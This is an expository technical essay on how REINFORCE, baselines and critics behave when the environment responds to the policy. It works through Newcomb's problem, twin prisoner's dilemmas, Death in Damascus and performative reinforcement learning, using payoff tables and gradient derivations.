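# How baselines, critics and advantage normalisation in policy gradient training affect causal and policy-level decision making

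## What would it mean for training to favour causal or policy-level reasoning?

Reinforcement learning trains systems such as robots, game-playing programs and language models by trial and error. The system acts, its environment returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that actions followed by high reward become more common. The system's *policy* is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions. Its parameters (the weights, in a neural network) determine those probabilities. *Policy gradient* methods change the parameters in small steps, each meant to raise the average reward.

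Almost every policy gradient method subtracts something from the reward, or rescales it, before using it. This reduces noise and, on the textbook account, doesn't change the average direction of learning. That account assumes the environment responds only to what the system does. Some environments also respond to what the system is *likely* to do, because they contain a predictor, a rival who has studied the system's habits, or a second copy of the same program. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about how to choose in such settings, and the two main camps give opposite advice. Training in these settings could therefore push a system towards either camp's advice, and the noise-reducing steps may contribute to that push.

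### How the update works

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the basic algorithm, REINFORCE. After each trial it changes a parameter θ by

Δθ = α (r − b) · ∂ log π(a) / ∂θ

where r is the reward, α a small positive step size, π(a) the probability that the policy gave to the action a it actually took, and b a number called the baseline. The last factor is the *score function*. It points in whichever direction makes action a more likely, so the update raises the probability of an action when r exceeds b and lowers it when r falls short. For an agent with two actions and one parameter, which takes a given action with probability p through the usual S-shaped logistic curve, the score function is 1 − p when that action comes up and −p when the other one does.

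Williams proved that the average of these steps is α times the gradient of expected reward, although single steps can point in other directions. The proof requires the baseline to be independent of the sampled action, given the parameters and the input. Williams also says he "tacitly" assumes that rewards are stationary, meaning that the same action on the same input always draws its reward from the same distribution. This assumption fails when the environment responds to the policy, because the reward for an action then changes with the parameters.

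Noise is a problem because one sample carries little information. Suppose two actions always pay 10 and 15, and the agent picks each half the time. With no baseline, sampling the 10 produces a step of size 5 towards the worse action (the score, 0.5, times the reward, 10), and sampling the 15 produces a step of 7.5 towards the better one. The average step is 1.25 towards the better action. Each individual step is four or six times as large as the average, and half of them go in the wrong direction.

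Subtracting a *baseline* of 12.5, the average reward, turns the 10 into −2.5 and the 15 into +2.5. Every step is then exactly 1.25 towards the better action, whichever action is sampled. The average step is the same as before, but the noise is gone. Real problems are never this tidy, but this is the effect engineers want. One learning goal in *Policy Gradient Methods*, a set of university course notes, is to explain how baselines reduce variance "without altering the expected gradient".

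Nobody knows the average reward in advance, and it changes as the policy changes. A *critic* is a learned estimate of it. The simplest kind is a running average of past rewards, which Williams discusses. A more elaborate critic, often a separate neural network, predicts reward from the current input. In long tasks, training can use this prediction in place of rewards that have not arrived yet.

The difference r − b is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the outcome was than the baseline. Many algorithms also rescale it, for instance by dividing it by its spread within a batch. Williams acknowledged that his analysis gave no grounds for preferring one baseline to another. People used baselines because they were generally believed to improve learning.

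### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. She has already made her prediction and left. Should the agent take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing")?

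*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. If the predictor is 99% accurate, learning that one had one-boxed would indicate a payoff of $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the action with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause. The contents of the box are already settled, so CDT recommends two-boxing, which yields $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast as one between efficacy and auspiciousness, in that a good decision should bring about a good outcome rather than merely indicate one.

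The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a second chooser who thinks exactly as the agent does. Each must cooperate or defect, in separate rooms. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, both get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the same four amounts as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the box, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. CDT recommends defecting because the agent's choice doesn't affect the twin's, while EDT recommends cooperating because cooperation is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too.

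A third family of theories evaluates the rule behind the act. We can call this "policy-level reasoning", which means choosing as if one were selecting the whole policy, including how others respond to it. Functional decision theory (FDT) grew out of the theory in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). An FDT agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The twin runs the same procedure and the predictor has an accurate model of it, so the agent cooperates with the twin and one-boxes. Updateless decision theory (UDT) began with Wei Dai's 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* summarises it as the view that the best agent is the one with the best policy, meaning the best mapping from observations to actions, as judged by the beliefs it held before observing anything.

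On both problems, then, EDT and the policy-level theories agree. They come apart elsewhere. In the smoking lesion problem a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Standard EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking would be bad news. FDT recommends smoking, because a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of the agent's decision. (Some versions of EDT also recommend smoking, but these recommend two-boxing as well.)

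Dai's post works through a case that separates UDT from EDT. A coin comes up heads, and a predictor asks the agent for $100. Had it come up tails, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it expected the agent to pay on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT both recommend refusing. UDT recommends paying, because the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average before the toss. Cooperating with a copy therefore shows that an agent does not act as CDT recommends, but shows little about which alternative it follows, if any.

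Philosophers have not settled any of this. The usual defence of two-boxing is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, as someone might reward people for picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to the decision, not to how the agent reaches it, and that anyone can get the million by predictably one-boxing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is not persuaded. In his review *On Functional Decision Theory*, he considers a variant where both boxes are transparent and holds that taking both is the rational choice, even though most people who do so leave with $1,000 and almost all who take only one leave with a million.

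The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a compromise in which a causal decision theorist can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor looks, but still insist that one-boxing is irrational once she has looked. Training cultivates dispositions, so an engineer who fully accepted CDT, and knew that a predictor would later inspect the system, would want to train a one-boxer. "Training favours causal reasoning" therefore has to mean that training produces a system that acts, or thinks, as CDT recommends once the boxes are in place, not that it produces the system a causal decision theorist would have ordered.

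### Two payoff tables

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) adapted Newcomb's problem so that a learning algorithm can face it repeatedly. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not its action. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, using a random draw independent of the agent's.

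| | Box full (probability p) | Box empty (probability 1 − p) | Average at a given p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Two-box | 15 | 5 | 10p + 5 |

At every fixed p, two-boxing gives 5 more reward than one-boxing. But the policy's average reward, with each action weighted by its probability, is p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which rises with p. A policy that always one-boxes earns 10, compared with 5 for one that always two-boxes. Bell and colleagues use a more general model in which rewards and transitions may depend on the policy as well as on the action taken. We can call any such setting a *policy-dependent environment*.

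The separate draw matters because in most versions of the story the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy, which Bell and colleagues point out turns the problem into an ordinary one. With these payoffs and 99% accuracy, one-boxing would average 9.9 and two-boxing 5.1, so any competent learner would learn to one-box. They think their version is more realistic for AI, since a program can randomise its actions while anyone with its source code can still work out the probabilities.

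Value-based learners estimate how much each action is worth and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that if such a learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, it converges to a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one whose chosen actions are all still best once the environment has responded to that policy. In this table the only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time, which is also the worst policy available. Policy gradient methods aim to increase the average reward itself, so they might do better.

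The second table comes from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a research note on the language model Kimi K2.6. Two copies of a model with the same weights get the same prompt. A copy that cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other copy 2. Both copies cooperate with the same probability, again written p, but each samples its own answer.

| | Copy cooperates (probability p) | Copy defects (probability 1 − p) | Average at a given p |
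|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 | 2p − 1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 | 2p |

Defecting pays 1 more at every fixed p, and the average reward is simply p.

The two tables are the same problem in different units. Dividing every entry in the Newcomb table by 5 and then subtracting 1 gives the twin table. If the copy makes its own separate draw and only one player's reward enters the update, any difference in how a training method behaves on the two tables must come from this shift and rescaling, which are the kinds of change that baselines and normalisation make.

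In both tables, the quantity that training aims to maximise (5 + 5p or p) already includes the environment's response, so the objective is a policy-level one. But training learns from single actions and the rewards that followed them, and in those samples two-boxing and defecting look better. Part of the true gradient comes from changing the action and part from the environment's response to a changed policy, and an update built from sampled actions may well miss the second part.

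### Timid cars

A milder version of this problem occurs at road junctions. Bell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning. Other drivers cannot tell which style it has picked and treat it the same either way, so the car presumably does better on careful days. The manufacturer then deploys thousands of careful cars. Other drivers learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off, which makes careful driving much slower than the trial suggested. Giving way corresponds to two-boxing because it is the better move at any one junction, given what other drivers already expect, but a reputation for it leaves the car worse off.

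Some drivers do behave like this. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* describes a TikTok user who goes ahead of Waymo's robotaxis at stop signs, even when the robotaxis have right of way, because she knows they will stop. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang (2022) showed 36 people videos of traffic situations, told them whether the other vehicle was automated, and asked what they would do. Aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of automated vehicles than of human-driven ones, while defensive drivers treated the two alike. The sample was small, and the study recorded stated intentions rather than actual driving. Wilkins's *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* reports that Waymo has been experimenting with making its cars "confidently assertive".

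### What "disposition" can mean

The claim that training gives a system a causal disposition could be about how the system acts, how it reasons, or which decision theory it endorses when asked.

The claim about actions is the easiest to define, because it is just that p goes down. Most of the mathematics concerns only this claim. A one-parameter agent that drifts towards two-boxing does not represent causation, so calling it a "CDT agent" means only that its behaviour matches what CDT recommends.

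It is harder to tell which reasoning training favours. A language model usually writes out some reasoning before it answers, and a policy gradient update makes the whole sampled text more or less likely, so an update that favours defecting can also favour the arguments for it. But different arguments can lead to the same action. The case for cooperating might be evidential, policy-level, or based on concern for the copy's payoff. In the last case, CDT would also recommend cooperating if the agent cares equally about both players, since it gives up 1 for the copy to gain 2. The Kimi note includes a sample from the first step of training, in which two market vendors each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. The reasoning starts with the conclusion that slashing dominates, changes direction several times, and ends with holding, largely on the grounds that two copies reading the same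 sheet will produce matching outputs. In fact, the scoring compared each answer with other, separately sampled answers, which could and did differ. The choice therefore rested partly on a mistaken belief about the set-up, and it is hard to say which decision theory the sample expresses.

The update affects which decision theory a model endorses even less directly. A model can defect in every game and still argue for EDT when asked about decision theory. Training on games changes a model's stated philosophy only if the effect generalises from choosing moves to answering abstract questions, and we can't tell from the REINFORCE formula whether it will. The Kimi note reports that it did to some extent in one model, so endorsement is worth measuring separately.

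## What does a policy gradient update reinforce when the environment responds to the policy?

REINFORCE is meant to raise average reward, which in the Newcomb table would mean more one-boxing. It uses sampled actions to estimate how average reward changes with the policy. When the environment responds to the policy, this estimate leaves out the change in reward that comes through the environment's response.

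### Two terms in the gradient

Write R(a, π) for the average reward that follows action a when the policy is π. The policy's overall average reward is

J = Σ π(a) · R(a, π)

where the sum runs over the actions. Changing the parameters changes both factors, so the product rule gives two sums (∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters):

∇J = Σ ∇π(a) · R(a, π) + Σ π(a) · ∇R(a, π)

The first sum, the *action term*, measures the effect of changing the action probabilities while the environment's response stays fixed. The second, the *policy term*, measures the effect of a change in that response while the action probabilities stay fixed. In an ordinary environment, R doesn't depend on the policy, so the second sum is zero and the textbook formula is complete.

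In the Newcomb table, the agent has one parameter and p is a logistic function of it, so p rises at a rate of p(1 − p) as the parameter rises. One-boxing earns an average of 10p and two-boxing earns an average of 10p + 5, so shifting probability to one-boxing gives an action term of −5 · p(1 − p). A higher p also makes the predictor fill the box more often, which raises the average reward for both actions and gives a policy term of +10 · p(1 − p). The total is +5 · p(1 − p), which is the gradient of the average reward, 5 + 5p. In the twin table, the corresponding coefficients are −1, +2 and +1.

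### Why REINFORCE recovers only the first term

Without a baseline, the average REINFORCE step is proportional to the average of r · ∇log π(a). Suppose the predictor's draw is independent of the agent's, given the policy. Then the rewards that follow action a average out to R(a, π), and the expected step is

Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) · R(a, π) = Σ ∇π(a) · R(a, π)

because π(a) · ∇log π(a) is just ∇π(a). This is exactly the action term. The policy term never appears, however many samples the agent collects.

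The reason is that the sample contains two random draws and the update uses the score function of only one. The probability that the predictor fills the box also depends on the parameter, so her draw has a score function too: 1 − p if the box is full and −p if it is empty. Adding it to the agent's score would give the correct gradient. At p = 0.5 the four possible outcomes are equally likely, and a worked example shows the difference (with a step size of 1):

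| Outcome | Reward | REINFORCE step | Step with the predictor's score added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box, box full | 10 | +5 | +10 |
| One-box, box empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box, box full | 15 | −7.5 | 0 |
| Two-box, box empty | 5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Average | 7.5 | −1.25 | +1.25 |

The two averages have the same size and opposite signs. An engineer usually can't add the second score, because that requires knowing how the predictor's probabilities depend on the agent's parameters.

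So training moves towards two-boxing while average reward falls. If we follow the average step, a step size of 0.01 takes the agent from p = 0.9 to p = 0.1 in about 530 steps, and its average reward drops from 9.5 to 5.5. Every step favours the action with the higher reward at that moment. A larger prize doesn't change the direction. With $1,000,000 in the opaque box and $1,000 in the transparent one, the action term is −1,000 and the policy term is +1,000,000 (each times p(1 − p)), and REINFORCE still follows the action term.

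### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues had already worked out much of what happens to value-based learners when the environment responds to the policy. They model such environments as *Newcomblike decision processes*. These extend the Markov decision process, the standard reinforcement learning model, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. Unlike most game theory, the Newcomblike version doesn't assume that others respond rationally. That seems right for road traffic, since few drivers compute a best response to a robotaxi.

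Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if it is ratifiable in the ordinary sense, as always two-boxing is. They call a policy *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it takes have equal value under that policy, whatever the value of the other actions. Always one-boxing is weakly but not strongly ratifiable, and it meets the weak condition trivially because it takes only one action.

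The theorem that value-based learners can settle only on strongly ratifiable policies has two conditions. The learner must, in the limit, almost always take the action with the highest estimated value, and its estimates must become accurate if its policy settles down. If the policy settled while still taking an inferior action, the estimates would eventually reflect the difference in value, and the learner would move away from that action. The second condition holds for several standard algorithms, including Q-learning and SARSA, if they try every action infinitely often, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment that responds continuously to the policy.

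If a learner stops exploring some actions, its estimates of their value may be inaccurate, and the theorem then guarantees only weak ratifiability. The learner could therefore keep one-boxing indefinitely because it no longer finds out what two-boxing pays. A value-based learner can reach the best policy in Newcomb's problem this way, but the same lack of information about untried actions could keep it on a bad policy in other problems.

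The idea of ratifiability comes from philosophy, where ratificationists hold, roughly, that a decision is rational only if the act it selects has the highest expected utility given that one has made that decision. Reinforcement learning already has the distinction between decision and act that philosophers had to work to draw, because the policy can serve as the decision and the sampled action as the act. Whether rationality requires ratifiability remains disputed. In game theory terms, a policy in a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy is ratifiable exactly when both players' using it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by switching alone. In the twin table, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

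Ratifiable policies can be good, and a game can have several. In a coordination game from Bell and colleagues, two players get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Against an opponent with the same policy, always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. The last policy makes the two actions equally valuable.

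### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy, but learners don't always find one. The paper's example is Death in Damascus, a problem that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in the 1970s. Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and anyone he meets there will die. He has already chosen the city based on a prediction of where the agent will be. In the version for learners, Death picks each city with the same probability as the agent does, and escaping him gives a reward of 10.

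Choosing either city with certainty earns nothing, while a fifty-fifty mix earns 5 on average. The mix is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But the common ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value except when it explores at random. It never mixes evenly between two actions, so its policy can't converge if it keeps exploring.

*Softmax* learners do better because they can mix actions. They give each action a probability that rises smoothly with its estimated value, and a temperature setting controls how random their choices are. Bell and colleagues tested them on an asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two times in three. Under that policy the estimated value of Aleppo is about 6.7, while always going there would earn 5. The researchers lowered the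 temperature at different speeds, with at least 20,000 runs per speed, and checked after 5,000 rounds whether the estimated value of Aleppo was at least 5.5. The learners reliably found the mix if the temperature fell slowly enough.

Slow cooling doesn't always make a policy converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is an even mix, but where a softmax learner close to that mix tends to move further from it. They proved that the learner's policy almost surely never converges. Rock-paper-scissors may be a simpler example, if a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent picks each move with the same probability as the learner. Playing rock every time would be ideal, since every round would be a draw. But once the learner mostly plays rock, paper usually wins, so the learner switches to paper, and then scissors becomes the better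 move. In five simulated runs, ε-greedy learners kept cycling through the moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. The simulations support the conjecture that these learners never settle, but it has not been proved.

### What this implies for policy gradients

Bell and colleagues leave policy gradient methods to later work. The two-term derivation gives a partial answer for problems with a single state. Suppose the policy has one parameter per action and turns these parameters into probabilities with the softmax formula. The average REINFORCE step for the parameter of action a is then proportional to

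π(a) · (R(a, π) − J)

The average update leaves a policy unchanged exactly when all the actions that the policy takes have the same average reward, which is the definition of weak ratifiability. REINFORCE keeps no table of action values, but the same condition applies to learners that do.

Always one-boxing is one of these resting points, but it is unstable. At p = 0.99 the average step still points away from one-boxing, but its size is only about −0.05, compared with −1.25 at p = 0.5. A policy that nearly always one-boxes can therefore stay that way for a long time before the drift becomes noticeable.

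Omitting this term isn't always harmful. The table below gives worked values for four problems, with the common factor p(1 − p) left out of every entry.

| Problem | p is the probability of | Action term | Policy term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one-boxing | −5 | +10 | +5 |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | cooperating | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Death in Damascus | staying in Damascus | 10(1 − 2p) | 10(1 − 2p) | 20(1 − 2p) |
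| Penalty for uneven mixing | the first action | +1 | −200(p − ½) | 1 − 200(p − ½) |

In Death in Damascus the two terms are equal, so REINFORCE's update is on average half the true gradient and moves the policy towards the even mix. In the first three problems the environment's response has the same probabilities as the agent's own action, so the policy term equals the action term computed with the rows and columns of the payoff table swapped. Swapping them changes nothing in Death in Damascus, because being in Damascus while Death is in Aleppo pays the same as the reverse. It makes a large difference in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing with a full box pays 15 while one-boxing with an empty one pays 0.

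The last row comes from an example that Bell and colleagues use to show that the best policy may not be even weakly ratifiable. Both actions incur a penalty of 100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of the first action, and the first action also earns 1. The best policy takes the first action with probability 0.505 and averages about 0.5. The action term is always +1, so REINFORCE keeps making the first action more common, and the policy's average reward approaches −24. The example needs only an environment that penalises predictability, whereas Newcomb's problem needs a predictor or copy.

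### Performatively stable and performatively optimal policies

A separate, more practical line of research reached the same distinction. A prediction or policy is *performative* if deploying it changes the world it was built for. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced a framework in which the deployed policy affects both rewards and transitions.

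A policy is *performatively stable* if no other policy would do better in the environment that it brings about, and *performatively optimal* if it earns the most once the environment has responded to it. Suppose the predictor in the Newcomb table expects one-boxing with probability p′ and the agent one-boxes with probability p. The average reward is then 10p′ + 5(1 − p). If p′ is fixed, the best choice is p = 0 whatever the value of p′, so the only stable policy is to two-box every time, which earns 5. If p′ always equals p, the best choice is p = 1, so the optimal policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. In a one-state problem like this, "performatively stable" and "strongly ratifiable" mean the same thing.

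Stability is a natural target because ordinary training pipelines lead to it. A company deploys a policy, collects data, trains the best policy for the conditions in that data, and deploys the new policy. Mandal and colleagues prove that this repeated retraining converges to a stable policy, given a suitable regulariser (an extra term that smooths the objective) and reasonable assumptions about the environment. They extend the result to a learner that takes gradient steps instead of re-optimising each time. In the Newcomb table, a single round of full retraining would turn a perfect one-boxer into a two-boxer. Similarly, a carmaker that retrained its cars on this month's traffic would optimise against the expectations that other drivers already have.

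Two papers from 2025 aim for optimal policies instead, and both have to supply the missing term somehow. Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, credit Bell and colleagues with being the first to propose a setting of this kind. Their version of the policy gradient theorem covers tasks with many steps. At each step, discounted by how far in the future it lies, the gradient contains

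A · (∇log π(a|s) + ∇log P(s′|s, a)) + ∇r(s, a)

where A is the advantage, s the current state and P(s′|s, a) the probability of moving to state s′. The first score function is the familiar one. The second belongs to the environment's own random response, like the predictor's score in the Newcomb example, and ∇r captures any direct effect of the policy on rewards.

One of their examples is a bank whose approval rate gradually changes the average credit score of its applicants. A bank that optimises for today's applicants chooses a different approval threshold from one that accounts for the shift, and gets a different average payoff. In their main experiment, on a small grid world with 20 random seeds, their algorithm reached an average return of about 18, or 11 with a bonus for randomness. Of two methods designed to find stable policies, one stayed near 0 and the other made no notable progress.

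These results support the basic diagnosis more than they offer a remedy. The algorithm needs derivatives of the environment's response, so it requires a model of how the environment reacts. The convergence guarantee is also loose. Even for the class of environments where it is tightest, it allows a shortfall about as large as the highest total return any policy could earn. The grid-world results are better evidence that the method works, though Basu and colleagues say the grid world is the only benchmark currently available.

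Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, assume that nobody knows those derivatives. Their method makes small random changes to the policy in opposite directions, deploys each altered policy, lets the environment respond to it, and compares the returns. In the Newcomb table, deploying p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 gives average rewards of 8 and 7. The difference of 1, divided by the gap of 0.2, is the true slope of 5. No model of the predictor is necessary, because her response is already in the returns. (Evolution strategies, which also compare whole perturbed policies, can recover the missing term in the same way.)

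This approach requires many deployments. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of policy evaluations by at least sixteen, and each evaluation has to take place after the environment has reacted to that policy, which is easy in a simulator but slow on public roads. The guarantee of reaching the optimal policy also requires an entropy bonus, a reward for acting randomly, that is strong enough to outweigh the environment's sensitivity to the policy. The objective therefore has to favour randomness more when the environment responds more strongly.

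### Is model-free learning evidential or causal?

A model-free learner estimates which actions bring high reward without modelling its environment. Researchers have linked such learners to both sides of the debate over Newcomb's problem. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that following what psychologists call the law of effect, which means choosing actions that were followed by high rewards in similar problems, amounts to EDT. But in the Newcomb table, Bell and colleagues' theorem points to two-boxing, as CDT recommends. Oesterheld also co-wrote the paper with Bell, which suggests that the results don't really conflict.

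They differ in what the predictor responds to. Suppose first that she responds to the action itself, predicting each choice with a fixed accuracy q. With the payoffs in the Newcomb table, the average reward is 10q for one-boxing and 15 − 10q for two-boxing, so a learner that repeats highly rewarded actions will one-box whenever q exceeds 0.75. The algorithm doesn't need to represent the predictor, because the correlation between the action and the box's contents is already in the data.

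*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) reports almost exactly this experiment. Two underwater robots face two oil leaks, and each must decide whether to risk damage by making a repair. The payoffs, in thousands, are those of the twin table with 3 subtracted from every entry. In the Newcomb version, the robot's choice was predicted correctly with a fixed probability. Unmodified SARSA learned to repair when this accuracy was high and not to repair when it was low, and chose roughly at random when it was around 0.75. Each result was averaged over 50 runs of 10,000 rounds.

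In Meyer and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma version, the other party's choice didn't track the robot's, and the same algorithms, rewarded for the robot's own payoff, learned not to repair. The paper therefore got both of the supposedly conflicting results with the same payoffs, by changing what the other party responded to. The robots did learn to repair when they were rewarded with the sum of both payoffs. The two-term split explains why rewarding the sum works for copies. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its copy's by 2, which is the size of the policy term that REINFORCE misses.

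If the predictor tracks only the probability p of one-boxing, as in the table at the start of this chapter, one-boxing today gives no information about today's box beyond what the policy already implied. The learner still computes an evidential quantity, the average reward given the action, but under a fixed policy this equals the causal one. An evidential decision theorist who knew p exactly would two-box as well, for the same reason. Asking which theory the algorithm contains is therefore misleading, because it learns from whatever correlations its data include. A separate random draw removes the correlation that would have favoured one-boxing. If the predictor shared the agent's random draw, that correlation would return, and the ordinary score function would capture it.

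Repeated play can cause a similar confusion. If the predictor fills today's box based on what the agent did yesterday, one-boxing has an ordinary causal effect on tomorrow's reward. A learner that gives enough weight to future rewards can learn this, and CDT would also recommend one-boxing.

A predictor's overall success rate doesn't show which kind she is. If an agent one-boxes with probability p = 0.99, the box is full 99% of the time. Even when the prediction and the action are drawn separately, they match in about 98% of rounds, far above the 0.75 threshold. But almost all of those matches come from rounds in which the agent one-boxes. When it two-boxes, the box is still full 99% of the time, so two-boxing averages 14.9 and one-boxing 9.9. The update can compare the two actions only through these rare two-boxing rounds, and the comparison favours two-boxing.

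## Can subtracting a baseline change which action is reinforced on average?

REINFORCE drifts towards two-boxing in the Newcomb table even without a baseline, so baselines don't start the drift. Under fairly broad conditions, they don't strengthen, weaken or reverse it either, and the proof is short enough to check by hand.

### Control variates

Baselines are a special case of a general technique in statistics. Suppose a shop estimates its average daily sales over a year from 20 randomly chosen days. Those days averaged 15 degrees, the whole year averaged 12, and each extra degree brings in about 10 more sales. The sample was 3 degrees too warm, so the shop subtracts 30 from its estimate. Over many such samples the corrections average out to zero, because random samples are on average no warmer or colder than the whole year, but each correction removes some of the chance error from its own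 estimate.

Statisticians call the subtracted quantity a *control variate*. If f is the noisy quantity whose average we want and φ is the control variate, then

Var(f − φ) = Var(f) − 2 Cov(f, φ) + Var(φ)

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Cov is the covariance, which is large when f and φ rise and fall together. The noise falls if twice the covariance exceeds the variance of φ. We also must know the average of φ, since otherwise we would only replace one unknown with another.

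In REINFORCE, f is the reward times the score function, and φ is the baseline times the score function. Because they share the score function, f and φ tend to rise and fall together. The average of φ is zero.

### Why the baseline drops out

Recall that with two actions, the score is 1 − p for the action that the policy takes with probability p and −p for the other one. A fixed baseline b therefore contributes, on average,

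p · (1 − p) · b + (1 − p) · (−p) · b = 0

The common action gets a small push each time and the rare action gets a large push the other way, and over many samples these cancel. The same holds for any number of actions:

Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) · b = b · Σ ∇π(a) = b · ∇(Σ π(a)) = b · ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The baseline can also be random, provided it is independent of the sampled action given the policy and the state. Its average is then the same for every action, so we can replace b with that average.

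This argument doesn't involve rewards, so it holds whether or not the environment responds to the policy. The proof in the appendix to Williams's paper uses two separate facts. The gradients of the action probabilities sum to zero, and once we specify the output, the weights have no further influence on the reward. The baseline needs only the first fact. Only the second fact fails in Newcomb's problem, so the baseline still adds no bias, but it doesn't remove the bias that was already there.

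Williams traces the practice to Richard Sutton's 1984 thesis, which called it *reinforcement comparison*. In Sutton's simulations of very small networks, REINFORCE with reinforcement comparison outperformed every other algorithm in the study. Williams's running average includes the reward from the previous trial but not the current one, because the proof holds only if the estimate doesn't depend on the current output or reward.

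*Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2004) analyses baselines as control variates and derives the baseline that minimises variance, which is often not the average reward. With two actions, the best constant baseline weights each action's average reward by the probability of the *other* action, since the rarer action has the larger score and can add more noise. Suppose an agent in the Newcomb table one-boxes 90% of the time. Its average reward is 9.5, but the best constant baseline is 13.5. The average step is −0.45 whichever baseline is used, but the variance of a single step is 17.2 with no baseline, 2.25 with the average reward and 0.81 with the best constant.

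Greensmith and colleagues also analysed critics that replace the observed reward instead of being subtracted from it. The control variate then doesn't generally average to zero, so errors in the critic can bias the update. The cancellation above therefore prevents this bias only when the critic is used as a baseline.

### What the proof requires

Common training methods break each of these conditions in one way or another, so it is worth separating them:

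1. All the data in the update come from one policy, the same one whose score function the update uses.
2. The baseline is statistically independent of the sampled action, given the policy and the state.
3. The baseline includes neither the sample's own reward nor any other reward that the sampled action affected. (This follows from condition 2, but it is easy to overlook when the baseline is an average over a batch.)
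4. The update only subtracts the baseline. It doesn't also multiply, divide or cap the result by an amount that depends on the sample.
5. The conclusion is about the average of one update from given parameters. It doesn't say where a run of many updates ends up.

Condition 2 allows the baseline to use a lot of information. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) shows that in a task with many steps, the baseline can use any of the earlier states, actions and rewards. It can also use facts that the agent can't observe. Greensmith and colleagues consider a baseline that depends on the hidden state of the environment, and its contribution still averages to zero. In a simulator, an engineer could easily give a critic this kind of information.

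*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the usual condition that the baseline must not depend on the sampled action. "Depend" has to mean statistical dependence here. The action has no effect on a baseline set before the agent acts, but the two could still be correlated if the same random draw influenced both, and the proof would then fail.

A baseline that depends explicitly on the action can badly bias the average update. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) points out that we can't take such a baseline outside the sum over actions, so it may not cancel. In the Newcomb table at p = 0.5, one-boxing averages 5 and two-boxing averages 10. If we subtract 5 after one-boxing and 10 after two-boxing, the average update is zero and the agent learns nothing. Several research groups nevertheless proposed action-dependent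 baselines, with methods intended to avoid this bias, and reported large reductions in variance. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the learned versions didn't reduce variance more than an ordinary state-dependent baseline did on common benchmarks. They read the earlier papers' code and traced the reported gains to small implementation choices that departed from the published methods.

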